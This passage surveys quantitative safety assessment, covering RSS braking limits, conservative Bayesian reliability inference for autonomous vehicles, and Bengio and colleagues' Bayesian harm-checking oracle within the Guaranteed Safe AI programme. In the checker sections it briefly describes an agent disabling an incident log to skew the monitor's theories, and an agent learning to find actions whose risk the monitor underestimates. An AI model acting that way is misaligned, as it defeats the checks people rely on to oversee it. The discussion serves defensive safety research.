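The comparison with speed limits works for assigning blame. A society can decide that a driver who leaves room for other cars to brake at 8 m/s² has taken reasonable care, and recordings of harder braking would not make that decision false. But when b_max is used to claim safety, it is a prediction about how hard other cars will brake, and it can be wrong. Drivers can obey a speed limit by slowing down, whereas obeying a braking limit could mean braking too gently for a child in the road. Intel itself doubts that restricting braking below what a car can physically do would be possible or tolerable, and Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a restriction would cause other crashes.

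A low b_max shortens the gap and shifts the blame for some collisions to the driver in front. A manufacturer that chooses its own value benefits from both effects, which is a reason to let a regulator choose it. The table above also suggests that the choice need not have drastic effects. At 20 m/s, raising b_max from 8 to 12 m/s² lengthens the gap by 8.3 m and reduces lane capacity by about 12%. Slippery roads are much harder to allow for, and the main uncertainty there is the car's own braking.

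### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use RSS, often with changes or alongside other models. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts traffic movements, estimates the limits from each road user's recent movements instead of using fixed values. This makes its predictions less cautious, but it may underestimate how hard a car can brake if the car has only braked gently so far.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as a secondary check on whether a tested car could have avoided a simulated crash. Its main reference is a model that brakes by degrees, as human drivers do, whereas RSS classifies a situation as either safe or unsafe.

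*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. Any network delay adds to the response time. In the 20 m/s example, an extra 0.2 s lengthens the required gap by 6.7 m, which is more than the gap grows when the front car is assumed to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s².

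## Conservative inference from partial expert beliefs

Assessors might need fewer test miles to show that a self-driving car is safe if they could use what engineers knew before testing, for example from checking its emergency-stop system. Bayes' rule combines earlier knowledge with test results, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, and few engineers can defend one. In conservative Bayesian inference, experts state only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the car's safety.

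Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, trace the problem to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that inference is valid.

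### The worst prior for a single belief

Suppose an expert is 1−x confident that the probability of failure on a demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average failure probability under the expert's prior, so the worst prior makes every value as high as the stated belief allows. It puts the 1−x exactly at y and the remaining x at 1, where the system always fails:

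chance of failure ≤ (1−x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy

For 99% confidence in 0.0001, this gives 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. That is about a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, just as q dominates δ in the ceiling on overall risk. To support a claim of 0.001 with a belief in 0.0001, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident of that belief, much more than "fairly confident".

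The bound is lower if the expert can also put an upper limit on how bad the bad case is. Strigini (2025), one of the method's developers, gives the example of newly certified airliners. If 90% of new models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but 10% have one on one flight in a hundred, a passenger on a new model has about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident on each flight.

### What successful operation adds

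A single success rules out the possibility that the system always fails, so the worst prior has to change. A system with a very high failure probability would be the most likely to fail next, but it would probably have failed already. The analyst therefore assigns the doubt x to the value between y and 1 that makes the next failure most likely, given that none has occurred. Bishop and colleagues calculated the resulting bounds for an expert who believes that the failure probability is at most 0.0005.

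| Demands without failure | Bound if the expert is 90% confident | Bound if the expert is 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

When x is small and the number of successes n is large, the doubt adds only about x/(2.7n) to y. These figures hold only if the test demands resemble later ones and testers notice every failure.

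The bound stays at or above y however many successes are observed, because the expert has stated no belief about values smaller than y. The expert could add a belief about a smaller value, but Bishop and colleagues warn that people judge such extreme probabilities badly. They think experts would be more comfortable stating a probability that the system has no faults, since a simple design and a formal check of its correctness would be direct evidence for that. If the expert's 99% confidence includes 90% confidence that the system has no faults, the bound after 1,000 successes is 0.000032 instead of 0.000504.

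### Fatality-free miles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They took the US fatality rate for human drivers in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. The assessor supplies two beliefs:

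- **The engineering goal.** With confidence θ, the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers.
- **A lower limit.** The fatality rate cannot be below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The question is now whether the rate is below a limit, so the worst prior is different. It puts θ exactly at the goal ε and the remaining 1−θ just above the human rate p, where the car is too dangerous but hard to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the car is safe enough are approximately

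θ/(1−θ) × e^(n(p−ε))

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles.

| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Conventional test, or a uniform prior | 275 million |
| θ = 0.1 | 476 million |
| θ = 0.5 | 273 million |
| θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| θ = 0.95 | 0 |

The conventional figure, from a study by RAND, a US research organisation, is the distance over which a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 95% chance of at least one fatality. The conservative method needs fewer miles once the assessor is about 50% confident that the car meets the goal, and none at 95%. The saving therefore comes entirely from this confidence, θ. Waymo, the largest operator at the time, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) published *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems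 from Operational Testing*, a longer version of the work.

Companies also report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues reject using a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety, even though disengagements are far more common than fatalities and so provide more data. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and fail to step in when they should, which also lowers the rate. And a favourable trend over many versions does not show that the latest update is an improvement.

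### When a convenient prior is too optimistic

Analysts often choose a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, because it looks neutral and makes the calculation easy. The prior's shape hardly affects the result when the data contain many failures, but it matters a lot when they contain few or none, and there may have been no reason to believe that shape was right.

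*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) measures how much a reliability claim depends on the shape of the prior. Under a uniform prior, software that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges, such as 99.99% for failure probabilities above 0.0001, and used the most pessimistic prior consistent with those probabilities. Supporting the same claim then took 46,861 demands without failure.

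The uniform prior spreads the 99.99% evenly over failure probabilities up to 1, so a few thousand successes rule out most of it. The worst prior puts it all near one failure in 4,000 demands, and software with that failure rate could easily survive a few thousand demands. An expert who believes only the three probabilities has no grounds for ruling out the worst prior, so the uniform prior cuts the required testing by about nine tenths only by assuming how the 99.99% is distributed.

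A prior chosen for convenience can be even more optimistic after failures. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet has had 43 fatalities and the company wants 95% confidence that its fatality rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, even with θ = 0.9, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior.

### A wrong starting belief

The worst prior protects against details the expert left out, but not against errors in what the expert said. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the system met the goal but should have been only 50% confident. After 69 million fatality-free miles, the method gives 95% confidence when the correct figure is 68%. The tests with seed questions found that such overconfidence is common. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and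 the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments were badly wrong.

The lower limit on the failure rate becomes very important after an accident. The worst prior then puts probability θ on the lowest permitted rate, where a fatality would be almost impossible, so a single one is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. With one fatality and θ = 0.9, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a company would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles if the lower limit is one in 10¹⁵ miles, but 2.2 billion if it is one in 10¹². An auditor should therefore examine this limit before any accident occurs, when nobody has a reason to choose a convenient value.

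Analysts can also go wrong by reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that maximises the chance of failure on the next demand differs from the one that minimises confidence in a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior to answer the other question always gives an over-optimistic result.

### Different roads and new software

Miles driven in one city are evidence about another only if someone judges the two to be comparable. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. If the car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city and this probability is 100%, the car needs no testing in the second. At 99%, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city. This is because the assessor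 was 90% confident that the car met its goal in the first city and has no equally strong belief about the second. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

Conditions also vary within a city. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises using one accident rate for all miles, as the conservative method does. In an invented example, he divides driving into five kinds of condition and expects 10% of miles to be in the most dangerous kind. A small fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, a quarter of them in those conditions. Popov's model now expects 23% of future miles to be in the most dangerous conditions, so its predicted accident rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile despite the perfect record, whereas a model with a single rate predicts a lower rate than before.

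The rise depends on treating the test routes as a sample of future driving. If the company chose hard routes on purpose, they are weak evidence of where customers will drive. But a company could also collect millions of easy motorway miles and then sell the car for use in cities, which supports Popov's criticism.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that a worst prior is the worst only for a given model and set of evidence. The conservative analysis would have been at least as cautious as Popov's if it had distinguished the same conditions. This is correct, but someone has to judge which conditions matter, and that judgement is another human input.

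The usual calculation treats each decision as independent of the one before. When Salako and Muhammad allowed some doubt about this, confidence first rose as the failure-free run got longer, then fell towards zero, because a very long run could mean only that the car had stayed in easy conditions. The fall came much later when they allowed little doubt.

### Too pessimistic to act on?

Bishop and colleagues concluded in 2011 that bounds based on prior beliefs alone were too conservative to be useful. Failures can make the bounds even more conservative. In the 2025 analysis by Salako and Muhammad, if the expert gives probabilities for only two ranges of the failure probability, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, no matter how many successes come before or after it. Salako and Muhammad call the objection that this is too conservative "misguided", because the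 expert's stated beliefs don't rule out software that nearly always fails and has been extremely lucky. An expert who finds that possibility absurd can add a belief that excludes it, preferably before the failure.

Their reply explains the result, but a company still has to decide whether to put cars on the road. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes increasing use in stages, each short compared with the safe operation before it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no dangerous faults, but doesn't know how likely an accident is if it has them. Before any driving, the chance of an accident could be as high as 10%. After any number of safe miles, the chance of an accident while driving a tenth as many again is at most about 0.4%. Doubling the mileage in one step would raise that limit to 2.6%.

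If the car belongs to the 10%, it is still unsafe when released in stages and may eventually have an accident, but the accident is more likely to happen while few cars are in use and the company can withdraw them. The first stage has no earlier record to rely on, so it needs other protection, such as a safety driver.

Some engineers object to using the numbers at all and would rather spend the effort on good design and testing. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, summarises their view as "don't make up numbers!" and rejects it. A regulator who approves a car accepts some level of doubt whether or not anyone writes it down, and a written figure at least gives other people something to challenge.

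### Use for learned systems

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show how the method could support a safety case for a machine-learned component. Their example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor errs on at most about one decision in nine billion, and needs 95% confidence in a looser limit.

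Whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of error matters only after the monitor makes one. Suppose the monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was, and has a lower limit for the frequency of each kind, needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors used a worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and keep the lowest confidence.

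They describe the reliability targets as illustrative, and the log extract is synthetic, so the example demonstrates the calculation but is not a safety case for a real car. In their conference slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) were still asking the audience for case-study projects.

### Asking a panel for x and y

An analyst can take y from the safety requirement and ask the panel only for x. Salako and Muhammad suggest describing possible successes and failures to experts and asking how surprised they would be by each. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved safe. The analyst could then ask, "Of 100 driving systems that passed these checks, how many would turn out to have a fatality rate above y?" No system has a long enough record to answer this for a y of one fatality per nine billion miles. The analyst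 could also ask about higher values of y, for which records exist, and use all the answers together to limit the worst-case prior.

Disagreement within the panel can change the result considerably. Suppose that, in the road-testing example, three experts are 99%, 95% and 70% confident that the car meets the goal. The car would need no test driving at the middle figure, 88 million miles at the average of 88%, and 194 million miles at the lowest figure. Reporting only the middle figure hides the disagreement that matters most. The analyst should at least repeat the calculation for every value that someone on the panel can defend.

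Expert panels usually answer far too few seed questions to confirm an x of 0.01. To be 95% confident that statements an expert makes with 99% confidence are wrong no more than 1% of the time, an analyst would need about 300 such statements without an error.

The analyst also has to ask for x before the panel sees the road-test results. Experts who already know that a car has driven 50 million miles without a fatality will be more confident, and the formula would then count those miles twice. If the experts wrote down and dated their reasons, an auditor could check what they knew when they answered.

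## Priors over world models in Bayesian safety checks

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with uncertainty about a single number, such as a car's accident rate. For an AI agent that can take many kinds of action, the harm from each action needs to be predicted before the agent takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a checker that does this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The checker uses many theories of how the world works and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

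They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the right member. Using the most pessimistic member's forecast of harm avoids this, because it is at least as high as the right member's. But a large committee nearly always has someone who expects disaster from everything, so the checker has to drop theories that have become implausible without dropping the true one.

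### How the checker works

Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the checker applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. When the agent proposes an action, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the theories by their current weight.
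2. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fixed fraction, the threshold, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so this keeps every theory whose own weight is at least the threshold.
3. It calculates the probability of harm from the action under each theory it has kept.
4. It blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

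The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, this highest probability is never below the true probability of harm. The true theory must be in the set, an assumption statisticians call realizability, and its prior weight must be above zero. The threshold must also be lower than δ times that weight, so someone has to state how small the weight could be.

### Why the true theory keeps its place

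The proof concerns W, which is 1 divided by the current weight of the true theory. Suppose a sensor reads high half the time according to the true theory and 80% of the time according to its only rival. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so W is 2. A high reading lowers the true theory's weight to 0.385 and raises W to 2.6. A low reading raises the weight to 0.714 and lowers W to 1.4. The two readings are equally likely, so the average W after the reading is still 2.

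The same holds for any number of theories. Let wⱼ be the weight of theory j and pⱼ(z) the probability it gives to observation z, and write w\* and p\*(z) for the true theory. After observation z, Bayes' rule makes W equal to Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(z) / (w\*p\*(z)). Its average over the observations that can really occur is

Σ_z p\*(z) · Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(z) / (w\*p\*(z)) = (1/w\*) · Σ_z Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(z) ≤ 1/w\*

The p\*(z) cancels. The double sum is at most 1, because the weights add up to 1 and so do each theory's probabilities for all possible observations.

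A quantity like W, whose expected next value is never above its present value, is a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, a buyer who planned to sell at that point would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. In general, W has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls to δ times its prior weight. This holds for a run of any length, even if the agent's actions affect what it observes.

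With δ = 0.01 and a prior weight of 0.001, the true theory's weight has at least a 99% chance of always staying above 0.00001. As long as it does, a checker with a threshold just below 0.00001 keeps the true theory on its list. But if the real prior weight is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the true theory starts below the threshold, and the checker leaves it out from the first action if more plausible theories hold most of the weight. The same 99% guarantee would then require a threshold below 0.00000001.

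Bengio and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. Suppose a particular first observation has a 1% probability under the true theory but is certain under its only rival, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. In one run out of a hundred, that observation occurs, and the true theory's weight drops from 0.001 to almost exactly 0.00001 and stays there.

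The limit on harm applies to each action separately, so the overall risk still builds up over a long run.

### What people have to supply

People have to choose the theories and their weights, and nobody can look up the weight of a theory they have not identified. One common scheme treats theories as computer programs and halves the weight for each extra bit of length. Under that scheme, someone who underestimates the true theory's length by ten bits, little more than one typed character, will overestimate its weight about a thousandfold, which is the error in the example above.

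A much lower threshold protects against this error but makes the checker more cautious, because any theory on the list can block an action. At a threshold of 0.00001, up to 100,000 theories can each have enough weight to stay on the list, and at 0.00000001, up to 100 million can.

Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determined which features raised the payout. The machine exploded if a payout was too high. The 1,024 possible patterns started with equal weight, so the true one had a prior probability of about 0.001. With a very low threshold, the checker rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little. With a high threshold, explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, it did about as well as a simpler checker that averaged the theories'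 forecasts, sometimes with more explosions and a lower reward. The true pattern was always in the set, so the experiment shows how much reward caution can lose under ideal conditions but not what happens when realizability fails.

People also have to define harm. Suppose one theory counts the harm that actually happens and another counts the harm that an incident log records. They make the same predictions as long as the log works. If the agent disables the log, the records fit only the second theory, and the first theory loses weight even though it is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping the threshold low enough that the checker still considers both theories up to that point. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the checker can block the agent's first attempt to disable the log.

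### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory has no prior weight, more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and two wrong theories, such as one that heads comes up 70% of the time and another that it comes up 30% of the time. The weights swing between the two theories forever. Suppose heads is the harmful outcome and the threshold for keeping a theory is 0.00001. Whenever tails leads by 14 or more, the checker drops the 70% theory and puts the chance of harm at 30%, when it is really 50%. After 1,000 tosses, there is about a one in three chance that tails leads by at least that much.

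In other cases the data favour one wrong theory, which may not be the cautious one. Suppose a valve sticks on 1% of uses, but the only theories considered are that it sticks on 0.5% or 2%. In the long run, Bayes' rule favours the theory with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which here is 0.5%. After about 10,000 uses on average, the 2% theory falls below the threshold of 0.00001, and the checker goes from reporting twice the true risk to reporting half of it.

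Errors can be much larger for the probabilities of rare events. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) describe an analyst who assumes that a quantity follows a normal distribution. With enough data, the analyst learns the correct mean and standard deviation. But the true chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean can be as much as 14 million times what the normal distribution gives. They admit that anyone with a moderate amount of data would notice such an extreme case. Disasters tend to come from the tails, and somewhat fatter tails are harder to detect when the middle of the distribution looks normal.

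### Do small errors in a prior matter?

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a reassuring answer for rewards. They studied Thompson sampling, in which an algorithm draws one theory at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. They proved that using a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

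2H² · TV · B

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With TV = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over ten steps is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. The bound grows with the square of H, so at 500 steps it equals the largest possible total reward and no longer says anything. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for the worst pairs of priors, the loss really does grow this way.

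More alarmingly, Owhadi and colleagues find that two almost identical models can lead to opposite conclusions when data come from a continuous scale and the readings are precise enough. In one example, an analyst estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single reading of 0.5. The first model gives an estimate of 0.5. The second differs only in a tiny range around 0.5, where readings are a billion times less likely unless the average is close to 1. Because the reading falls in that range, the second model gives an estimate close to 1.

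More data can make this worse. In another example, the analyst is estimating the probability that a quantity exceeds 0.75, and knows the probability of each reading only to within a factor of 1.1. Before any readings, the highest estimate that any permitted prior gives is 0.5. After ten very precise readings, the highest possible estimate is 0.87, and after 50 it is above 0.999.

Bayesian inference is much more robust when there are only a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone who draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row should be 91% sure that it is the unfair one. Someone who wrongly believed the bag held a million coins would be only 0.1% sure after the same ten heads. But if the coin is the unfair one, that person would be 99.9% sure after 30 heads.

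*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a better prior led to more accidents. A simulated agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a grid. It moved in the intended direction 96% of the time and otherwise slipped in a random one. It avoided actions if it estimated that the chance of entering an unsafe square within two steps could be above 1%. The table gives averages for ten agents, each with 500 attempts and five possible actions.

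| Prior | Believed chance of moving as intended | Risk limit | Unsafe entries | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 75% | 1% | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate and confident | 96% | 1% | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate and confident | 96% | 0.33% | 1.1 | 421.3 |

The agent with the accurate prior correctly put the chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring square at 1%, so it would walk beside unsafe squares. The agent with the weak prior put that chance at 6.25% and kept further away, so its error happened to make it more cautious. With the stricter limit, the agent with the accurate prior had almost as few accidents and made more crossings.

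Exaggerating the danger did not reliably keep agents safe either. When Mitta and colleagues allowed diagonal moves, for a total of nine actions, agents with the weak prior entered unsafe squares 14.5 times and crossed only 17.6 times, while agents with the accurate prior entered unsafe squares 15.4 times. In the five-action version, agents with no useful prior entered unsafe squares 418 times in 1,500 attempts. They rated every action near an unsafe square as too risky, so they chose one at random and often kept repeating it.

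### Why these results are compatible

Lowering the true theory's weight from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes the prior by less than 0.001. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound implies that this change reduces a Thompson sampler's reward by at most 0.2 over ten steps, but it can remove Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee.

Simchowitz and colleagues average over many environments drawn from the correct prior. A theory with a weight of 0.001 is true in only one in a thousand of them, so neglecting it has little effect on the average, but a safety guarantee has to hold in that environment too. Their bound also excludes algorithms whose behaviour changes abruptly when a theory's weight changes slightly. The checker is such an algorithm, because a theory can block an action only if its weight is above the threshold.

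Averaging also explains the difference from Owhadi and colleagues, who look for the worst nearby prior after seeing the data. Under the first model in their example, a reading almost never falls in the tiny gap, so switching to the second model would rarely matter. When a reading does fall there, the two models lead to opposite conclusions. Owhadi and colleagues accept that such worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

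They also describe a small change that can fix a prior that excludes the truth. Adding a small weight ε in the truth's immediate neighbourhood changes the prior by at most ε, and with enough data the new prior leads to the truth, which the old one could never reach. Bengio and colleagues require the true theory to have positive weight for the same reason. Simchowitz and colleagues mention that a "grain of truth" in the prior is enough for good decisions over a very long run. In safety applications, however, the first disaster may happen long before then.

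Mitta and colleagues' experiment examines how an agent uses a prior. An accurate prior lets the agent take risks up to its risk limit, so if people set that limit too high, a more accurate prior can lead to more accidents.

### Auditing a prior

Analysts run **prior predictive checks** before using any real data. They generate imaginary data from the prior and ask people who know the system whether the results look plausible. For the bridge, the weak prior would produce an agent that slips on a quarter of its moves. Someone who had walked on the surface could object to that without knowing any statistics. The imaginary data should include accidents, because a prior can describe normal operation perfectly and still leave out the events that matter for safety.

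**Tests for prior-data conflict** measure how surprising the first real data are under the prior. If the agent on the bridge moves as intended 96 times out of 100, the weak prior assigns a probability of only about 1% to a result at least that high. The test would flag this prior, even though the prior led to the fewest accidents in the five-action version. A conflict therefore shows that the prior is wrong, but not whether the error is dangerous.

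A prior can also pass a check even though it excludes the true theory. Suppose a valve sticks on average once in 10,000 uses, but the prior contains only theories in which it never sticks. Under the true theory, the valve has about a 90% chance of working 1,000 times without a fault, so a test of that length would probably not reveal that the theory is missing.

**Sensitivity analysis** repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. An auditor could lower the checker's threshold by factors of ten and list every action that it newly blocks. Permission for each of these actions had depended on someone's judgement that a particular theory was implausible, and the auditor can ask an expert about that theory. But the auditor has to restrict the alternative priors, because Owhadi and colleagues show that if an analyst fixes only a few features of the prior, such as its average, and lets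 the rest vary, the answer can cover the whole possible range. The worst-case priors of conservative inference are easier to handle partly because each trial can only succeed or fail.

Owhadi and colleagues also mention posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst fits the model, uses it to generate simulated data, and compares them with the real data. For safety, the analyst should compare extremes, such as the highest pressure in a month, because a model can match the average well and still get the extremes wrong.

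None of these checks shows that the true theory is in the set. Seed questions could give some evidence about how often modellers leave it out. An auditor could give modellers the information available before each of 50 past accidents, ask them to write down their theories, and then count how often no theory on the list gave the real sequence of events a reasonable probability. Even if that never happened, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the modellers miss such events less than about 6% of the time. With δ = 0.01 and a q of 0.06, the chance that the checker underestimates the harm could still be almost 7%.

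### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making such models the basis of AI safety in general. Their framework has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It can be one model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, people would decide the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.
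- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Bengio and colleagues' checker is one possible verifier. The proof can be very reliable, since a small program can check it, but it covers only what happens in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to exaggerate the possible harm.

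They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Bridge engineers faced a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

The main objection is that checking the world model may be as hard as the original safety problem. To confirm that the true theory is in the set, someone would need to know which theories could be true of every situation the agent might meet. That is feasible for a valve but much less so for an agent that writes software, sends messages and makes purchases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they "remain challenging to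 construct". People also react to the systems around them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars, which would make earlier road tests misleading. The same change would also make a world model outdated.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exactly true if it overstates the harm. A bridge engineer who assumes heavier lorries than will ever cross doesn't need to know the weight of each one. This works if the model stays in use whatever the data show. Bengio and colleagues' checker may not keep it in use, because it protects only the true theory from being dropped. A false but cautious theory can lose weight until the checker drops it, as happened to the 2% theory in the valve example. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework also allows sets of models without probabilities, so no model loses weight. The checker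 would then be more cautious, and people would have to decide which models to remove.

Bengio and colleagues also note that no practical method yet exists for weighing so many theories quickly enough, and that full theories of the world would be too large to handle. They hope that partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might be enough and might remove the need for one completely correct model. Because they plan to use neural networks to estimate the weights, they also warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

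### Who would write and check the world model

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to build the tools for this approach, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped this would help persuade people that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

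In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann expects people and AI systems to write the models together. She argues that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. She wants tools that help people state what they know, even if it is tacit or spread across several organisations, and tools that help auditors find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. A monitor would check whether observations still fit the model while the system runs, but it would not catch an error in time if the first sign was an accident.

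According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build mathematical models of the processes. The page does not mention scoring the interviewees on seed questions, which are questions with known answers. Delivery times and stock levels would make good seed questions, because the team could compare the answers with company records within weeks.

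ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It stopped the part that would have developed specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools, cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications, and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also says events have disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

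ARIA gives urgency and faster results as reasons for choosing cybersecurity, but the choice also makes the world model easier to write. Engineers design software and hardware to follow exact rules, so they can state many of the relevant theories in full. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware.

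The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its revised plan still includes energy grids, medical devices and epidemics as later applications. Models of these would again depend on what people know about patients, weather and each other's behaviour.

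## Expert-estimated risk models for frontier AI

No world model is detailed enough to prove what will happen when millions of people can use and misuse a general-purpose AI model. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, still have to decide whether to release them. Most rely on capability thresholds, adding certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test. A threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect or how much of it the safeguards prevent.

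The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these methods and that researchers do not agree on what they are. One candidate is the procedure that the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It uses the judgement of expert panels where data are missing.

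### From a scenario to a number

Analysts begin with one type of attacker, target and method, such as criminals who use ransomware against small companies. They then write the expected harm in a year as a product:

harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

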